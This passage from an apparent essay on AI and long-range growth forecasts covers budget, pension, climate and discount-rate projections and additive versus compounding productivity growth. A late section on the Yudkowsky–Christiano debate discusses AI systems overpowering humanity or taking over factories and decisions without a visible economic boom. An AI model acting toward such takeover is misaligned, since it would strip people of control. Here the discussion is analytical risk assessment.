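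The evidence is mixed on Hanson's own measure, the share of income that goes to AI. That share is still tiny, as he said. In July 2026 the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was less than 0.1 percent of world output. The share would have to double more than nine times to reach half of world output, and it would get there in 2150 if it doubled about every 13 years. It has grown far faster than that since late 2022, when these companies had almost no revenue. But this growth may not last, because falling prices could keep AI's share small, as they did for computers.

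A date in the next century is easier to defend for the automation of physical work. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, but running a laboratory or a building site is much harder. Hanson's claim that the economy will double every few months depends on machines doing physical work too, but AI would only need to keep research going to prevent the pause in innovation he forecasts.

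AI could also affect population decline. Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, suggests that rapid AI progress may make it impossible to forecast any social trend, including birth rates, beyond a certain point. A projection that population will halve between 2060 and 2120 assumes that people will keep making the same choices about children, even though AI may have greatly changed the world by then.

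AI might also take over just enough research to offset the fall in population and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Income per person would then keep rising by about 2 percent a year, with neither Hanson's pause nor a new growth mode, even though AI was doing most of the research.

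## Long-range forecasts with and without a new growth mode

Official forecasters expect something close to that last outcome. They project growth a little below 2 percent a year for decades, and those who include AI expect its effect to be small.

### Budget and pension projections

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares economic projections for the US Congress. CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth over the next ten years, while an ageing population holds back the workforce. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts the AI effect at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036, which would make output only 1 percent higher in 2036. Total projected growth averages 1.8 percent a year, while the administration expects 3.0 percent. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation reports that CBO's projected growth over thirty years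 averages 1.7 percent and ends at 1.5 percent. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, told The Center Square that he would now assume a bigger boost from AI, though he doesn't think anybody can know the right figure.

Pension forecasters have to look further ahead. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* projects that American output will grow 1.7 percent a year from 2035 to 2100, nearly all of it from productivity, and output in 2100 would be 3.6 times its 2025 level. In the favourable scenario, growth is 2.5 percent a year and output would be 6.4 times its 2025 level. In the unfavourable scenario, growth is 0.8 percent and output would be 1.9 times its 2025 level.

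The actuaries who produced these figures discuss AI but do not raise their growth forecast for it. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) describes AI as a general-purpose technology and finds no agreement on how large its effect will be or how long it will last. It assumes productivity growth of 1.63 percent a year, well above the 1.2 percent of 2007 to 2019, and treats any boost from AI as help in returning to the 1.63 percent average. AI could therefore add 0.4 percentage points to productivity growth without changing the forecast.

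They also assume zero productivity growth in government and non-profit institutions, which make up about 17 percent of GDP, because statisticians define the output of those sectors by its cost. If AI let a tax office do ten times as much work with the same staff and budget, GDP would not change.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility includes AI in the central case of *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), in which economic growth averages about 1.5 percent a year over fifty years. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth rises from 0.8 to 1 percent a year, partly because of AI and partly because the damage from Brexit fades. If TFP grew by 1.3 percent a year, as it did before the 2008 financial crisis, output in 2075 would be 17 percent higher than in the central case. If it grew by only 0.2 percent, as it has since the crisis, output would be 35 percent lower.

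The OBR cites estimates that AI could add from under 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Yet its optimistic scenario is only about 0.4 points above its central one, because it bases both alternatives to the central scenario on British history. The range is a fair guide to how much ordinary growth has varied, but it doesn't cover even the published estimates of a moderate AI boom.

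### Forecasts to 2100 for climate research

Climate researchers need growth forecasts to 2100 because a larger economy tends to emit more and has more that climate change can damage. Most of these researchers use the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five storylines about population, technology and international cooperation. Income per person grows by roughly 1 percent a year in the slowest pathway and 3 percent in the fastest. The pathways have no probabilities attached, and none describes AI that starts a new growth mode.

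The economists Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus published a probabilistic forecast in 2018, using a survey of experts and a statistical model of past growth. Their median forecast is that world income per person will grow 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the possible growth rates follow a bell curve, the middle 80 percent run from 0.7 to 3.5 percent. At those rates, income per person in 2100 would be between 1.9 and 22 times its 2010 level.

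Even this wide range implies almost no chance of a new growth mode. On the same bell curve, the chance of growth averaging above 5 percent is about 1 in 240. A statistical model can hardly produce a different result if its data contain no change of growth mode.

| Forecast | Period | Central growth per year | Range | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, US output | 2026–56 | 1.7 percent | one path | adds 0.1 points in the first decade |
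| Social Security Trustees, US output | 2035–2100 | 1.7 percent | 0.8–2.5 percent | nothing added |
| OBR, UK output | next 50 years | 1.5 percent | about 0.6–1.8 percent | small effect in the central case |
| Climate pathways, world income per person | to 2100 | about 2 percent | about 1–3 percent | no separate case |
| Christensen and colleagues, world income per person | 2010–2100 | 2.1 percent | 0.7–3.5 percent (middle 80 percent) | no separate case |

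### Growth by equal additions

Most of these forecasts treat growth as a percentage that compounds. In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Jones, López-Salido and Philippon present evidence that TFP does not grow like that. (The first of them is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles or Benjamin Jones.) They compare two rules for next year's technology:

$$A_{t+1} = A_t\,(1+g) \qquad\text{or}\qquad A_{t+1} = A_t + b$$

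Under the left rule, TFP grows by a steady percentage *g* each year. Under the right rule, it grows by a steady amount *b*, so the percentage growth rate falls as *A* gets larger. American TFP since 1947 fits the right rule well, rising each year by about 2.5 percent of its 1947 level. After forty years TFP had doubled, so the same addition amounted to growth of 1.25 percent. On this view, the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists is the result of adding a constant amount to a growing total.

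Callum Jones and colleagues tested the two rules by forecasting American TFP ten years ahead from each year since 1890, estimating the trend only from data available at the time. Both rules allowed the trend to drift. The researchers began with 90 percent of the weight on compounding and updated it according to the probability each forecast had given to the actual outcome. The evidence was inconclusive until the 1970s, but by the end nearly all the weight was on equal additions, whose average squared error was less than half that of compounding. Equal additions also did better in most of the 23 countries in the study.

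A century-long forecast depends heavily on whether growth is assumed to be exponential or linear. An economy that compounds at 2 percent a year grows to 7.2 times its starting size in 100 years. If it instead adds 2 percent of its starting size each year, it only triples, and its annual growth rate falls to 0.7 percent by the end.

But the threefold figure and the evidence for equal additions are both about TFP. Income per person grows about one and a half times as fast as TFP, and the figures below are based on that ratio.

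| What happens to TFP over the century | Income per person after 100 years | Growth of income at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds at 1.25 percent a year | 6.4 times | 1.9 percent |
| Equal additions, starting at 1.25 percent | 3.4 times | 0.8 percent |
| Equal additions at the American pace since 1947 | 2.5 times | 0.7 percent |

The last row is lowest because the American addition now equals only about 0.8 percent of the current level. So even someone certain that no new growth mode will come can't say whether people in 2126 will be two and a half or seven times as rich as people today.

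There are reasons not to rely on the low figures. The test covers forecasts of ten or fifteen years, and a rule that works at that distance may fail over a hundred. Callum Jones and his co-authors themselves say they cannot reject a weaker form of compounding. The yearly addition also rose about three-and-a-half-fold in the 1930s and 1940s, which neither rule could have predicted. Earlier work by Philippon places similar breaks around 1650 and 1830.

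If AI caused another jump as large as that of the 1930s, American TFP growth would rise to about 2.9 percent a year and then slowly decline. Income growth would start at about 4.4 percent, far below the threshold for explosive growth. By the end of the century, income would be 7.8 times as high, about the same increase as a century of steady 2 percent growth would produce. The familiar 2 percent forecast may therefore already require AI, or something else, to be as important as the technologies of the early twentieth century.

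The evidence for equal additions doesn't rule out a faster mode either. In the idea-production equation, constant research effort produces equal additions if β is 1. But research effort rose many times over, and the additive rule doesn't explain why the additions didn't get larger. If machines multiplied research effort much faster than universities and companies ever did, the past pattern would be a poor guide to future growth.

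### A forecast with two branches

Anyone who gives explosive growth a substantial chance needs a forecast with two branches. In this example, world output in the ordinary branch grows by an average of 2 percent a year until 2100, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. In the explosive branch, it grows by 2 percent a year until 2070 and then by 30 percent a year until 2100, when it is about 6,300 times as large as in 2026. The table combines the branches using probabilities of explosive growth from 3 percent, the superforecasters' figure, to 52 percent, the figure implied by Besiroglu's estimates.

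| Chance of the explosive branch | Median output in 2100 (2026 = 1) | Mean output in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| 3 percent | 4.5 | 190 |
| 10 percent | 4.8 | 630 |
| 30 percent | 6.5 | 1,900 |
| 52 percent | 6,300 | 3,300 |

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth barely changes the median, which still falls in the ordinary branch, but it raises the mean more than a hundredfold, to 630. Ordinary growth contributes only 5 of that 630. Once the chance passes one half, the median moves to the explosive branch. Two forecasters who put that chance at 48 and 52 percent would therefore publish very different medians despite agreeing about nearly everything.

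The mean is also very sensitive to when the explosion starts, which nobody knows. With a 10 percent chance of an explosion, the mean is about 60 if it starts in 2080 instead of 2070, and about 10 if it starts in 2090. The median is 4.8 in all three cases.

Adding a third branch, for catastrophe, can pull the median back towards the ordinary forecast. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) plots five published futures for world income per person up to 2050, ranging from modest growth through an intelligence explosion to human extinction. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 percent to explosive growth, 10 percent to a catastrophe that destroys most output, and 80 percent to the ordinary branch. The two extremes cancel out, and the median returns to exactly 4.3. A reader who saw only the median would not know that the forecaster put the chance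 of an unrecognisable world at one in five.

### Debt, discount rates and climate damage

A finance ministry that based its borrowing on the mean forecast would be in serious trouble in nine cases out of ten. For public debt, the useful numbers are the median and the bad outcomes below it, and small differences in ordinary growth matter a great deal. In CBO's baseline, US federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP to 175 percent in 2056. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario by Yale economists in which productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years, up from 1.8 percent over the past decade. That faster growth alone would roughly stabilise debt as a share of GDP, provided displaced workers found new jobs.

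Faster growth reduces government debt less if governments have to respond to the harm AI does to people. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner model several combinations of faster growth, lost jobs and income shifting to the owners of capital. Even in the most severe scenario, debt in 2056 is about 126 percent of GDP, 49 percentage points below the baseline. But Elmendorf told The Center Square that this holds only if the government does nothing about the disruption, which he neither expects nor recommends.

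Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash estimate in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026) that a once-in-a-generation productivity boom could cut American deficits by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036. More than half of that gain could disappear if people lived longer and drew pensions for longer, if displaced workers needed support, or if more income went to capital, which governments tax less. Any improvement in public finances also depends on governments saving part of the gain. In the OBR's optimistic scenario, debt ends up lower by about 120 percent of GDP if public spending stays on its planned path, but hardly lower at all if spending keeps pace with the economy.

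Discount rates require a different number. They convert a future benefit into its value today. If the worth of an extra dollar is again inversely proportional to income,

$$\text{value today} = \frac{\text{future benefit}}{(1+\text{impatience})^{\text{years}}} \times \frac{\text{income today}}{\text{income then}}$$

With impatience of 1 percent a year, preventing $1 million of damage in 2126 is worth about $51,000 today if people are then 7.2 times as rich as we are, but about $123,000 if they are only three times as rich. Callum Jones and colleagues also conclude that growth by equal additions implies low discount rates, because future generations would not be much richer than we are.

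A 10 percent chance of explosive growth lowers both values by about a tenth, to roughly $46,000 and $111,000. Whether that growth makes the world a thousand or a million times richer barely affects the result, because an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing in either case. Choosing a discount rate therefore requires an estimate of how likely explosive growth is, but not of how large it would be.

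Economic growth affects the harm from climate change mainly through emissions and through what people can afford to spend on protection. If warming destroys 2 percent of output in 2100, the loss in dollars is larger in a richer world, but each dollar matters less, and under the same assumption about the worth of a dollar the two effects cancel. O'Neill and colleagues argue that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment because the scale of activity would overwhelm gains in efficiency. That has often happened before, but an economy with vast amounts of machine labour could also build clean energy much faster. A climate model therefore needs a separate emissions path for each branch, because an average of the two would match neither.

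### What a date for human-level AI leaves open

Explosive growth could come decades after AI outperforms professionals, so a forecast of AI's abilities is different from a forecast of growth. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to outperform professionals at non-physical work in 2050. If machines could also do all physical work by then, the example economy described earlier would reach explosive growth of 30 percent 47 years later, in 2097, with automated research, or 88 years later, in 2138, without it. A sudden jump in the amount of research would make those dates earlier, and slow progress in robotics would make them later.

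A question that defines transformative AI as AI that raises world growth to 20 or 30 percent could resolve "no" even if AI had radically changed the world, because much of the change might not show up in GDP. AI could also shift power without speeding up growth, for example if AI systems gained control over important decisions long before anybody used them to run factories.

A forecaster can avoid much of the confusion by estimating the chance that AI transforms the world separately from the chance that such a transformation shows up as very fast growth. Suppose someone gives a 60 percent chance that by 2100 AI will have changed the world as much as industry did, and a 50 percent chance that such a change would show up as growth above 30 percent. Their probability of growth that fast is then 30 percent. Reading this figure as their probability that AI will change the world that much would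 understate it by half.

### Ordinary growth before a catastrophe

In a 2021 debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that growth figures might look ordinary until shortly before AI destroyed humanity. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep AI out of most of the economy, so its abilities could grow in the laboratory without much effect on GDP. He also argued that a system capable of overpowering people could do so without first producing anything for sale. Christiano expected a more gradual change, in which world output would double within four years before it ever doubled within one. That would mean growth of about 19 percent a year well before the most extreme acceleration.

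Yudkowsky's scenario is more compatible with what economists say about slow adoption than it may seem, because the obstacles that delay AI's benefits, such as building permits and clinical trials, do little to stop someone who ignores the rules. Charles Jones observed about weak links that an attacker may need to break only one.

But a good reply from Christiano's side is that AI systems would need power stations, chip factories and robots to maintain them in order to survive without people. Building those would take a lot of investment, much of which would show up in GDP or energy use. Some warning is therefore likely if AI replaces humanity, but much less likely if people use AI to cause a disaster or if AI systems take over factories that people have already built.

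Ordinary growth is therefore some evidence of safety, but how much depends on whether one expects a visible boom before a catastrophe. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to an AI catastrophe within five years and thinks that half of such catastrophes would follow a visible boom. If growth is still 3 percent after the boom should have begun, the estimate should fall to about 5 percent. Someone who agrees entirely with Yudkowsky should not lower it at all. Growth forecasts cannot replace direct tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave.

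### Ten thousand years of growth

Karnofsky argued in 2021 that even today's growth rate can't last ten thousand years. At 2 percent a year, output after 8,200 years would be about 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present level. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Growth must therefore eventually slow, whatever happens with AI.

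An obvious objection to this calculation is that GDP measures value, which can grow without using more atoms, just as a better novel needs no more paper than a bad one. Trammell's work on new goods makes this objection stronger than it first appears. The calculation does not strictly rule out measured GDP rising until a single atom is worth more than today's world economy, though that is hard to believe.

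The argument is much stronger for energy. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, in about 420 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. A new growth mode would reach such limits far sooner. In a passage Karnofsky quotes on Cold Takes, Hanson points out that a mode that doubled every two years, which is slow by the standards of that forecast, would last only forty years even if it ran for twenty doublings.

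Both calculations assume that growth compounds. If output instead rose every year by 2 percent of its present level, it would be 201 times as large after ten thousand years. Energy use could rise by the same factor and still be a small fraction of the sunlight reaching the ground. So if the evidence for equal yearly additions holds over such long periods, the contradiction that Karnofsky found disappears. Growth could continue for ten thousand years, but people would barely notice it after the first few centuries.

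Karnofsky used the limits on growth to support his claim that this could be the most important century in human history. The limits show that rapid growth is a brief exception in a very long history, and that breaking with the past 150 years is not enough reason to dismiss a forecast. But they don't show that this century is the most important, since ten thousand years contain a hundred centuries, and the 420 years before energy use catches up with sunlight contain about four. The break could also be a slowdown, which Hanson now expects because of falling population.

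If no new growth mode comes, the economic case that this century is the decisive one is weak. At 2 percent a year, output would grow by a smaller factor over the next hundred years than it did over the last hundred. This century could still be decisive if AI causes a catastrophe or lets a small group take lasting control, but growth figures are not evidence for either.
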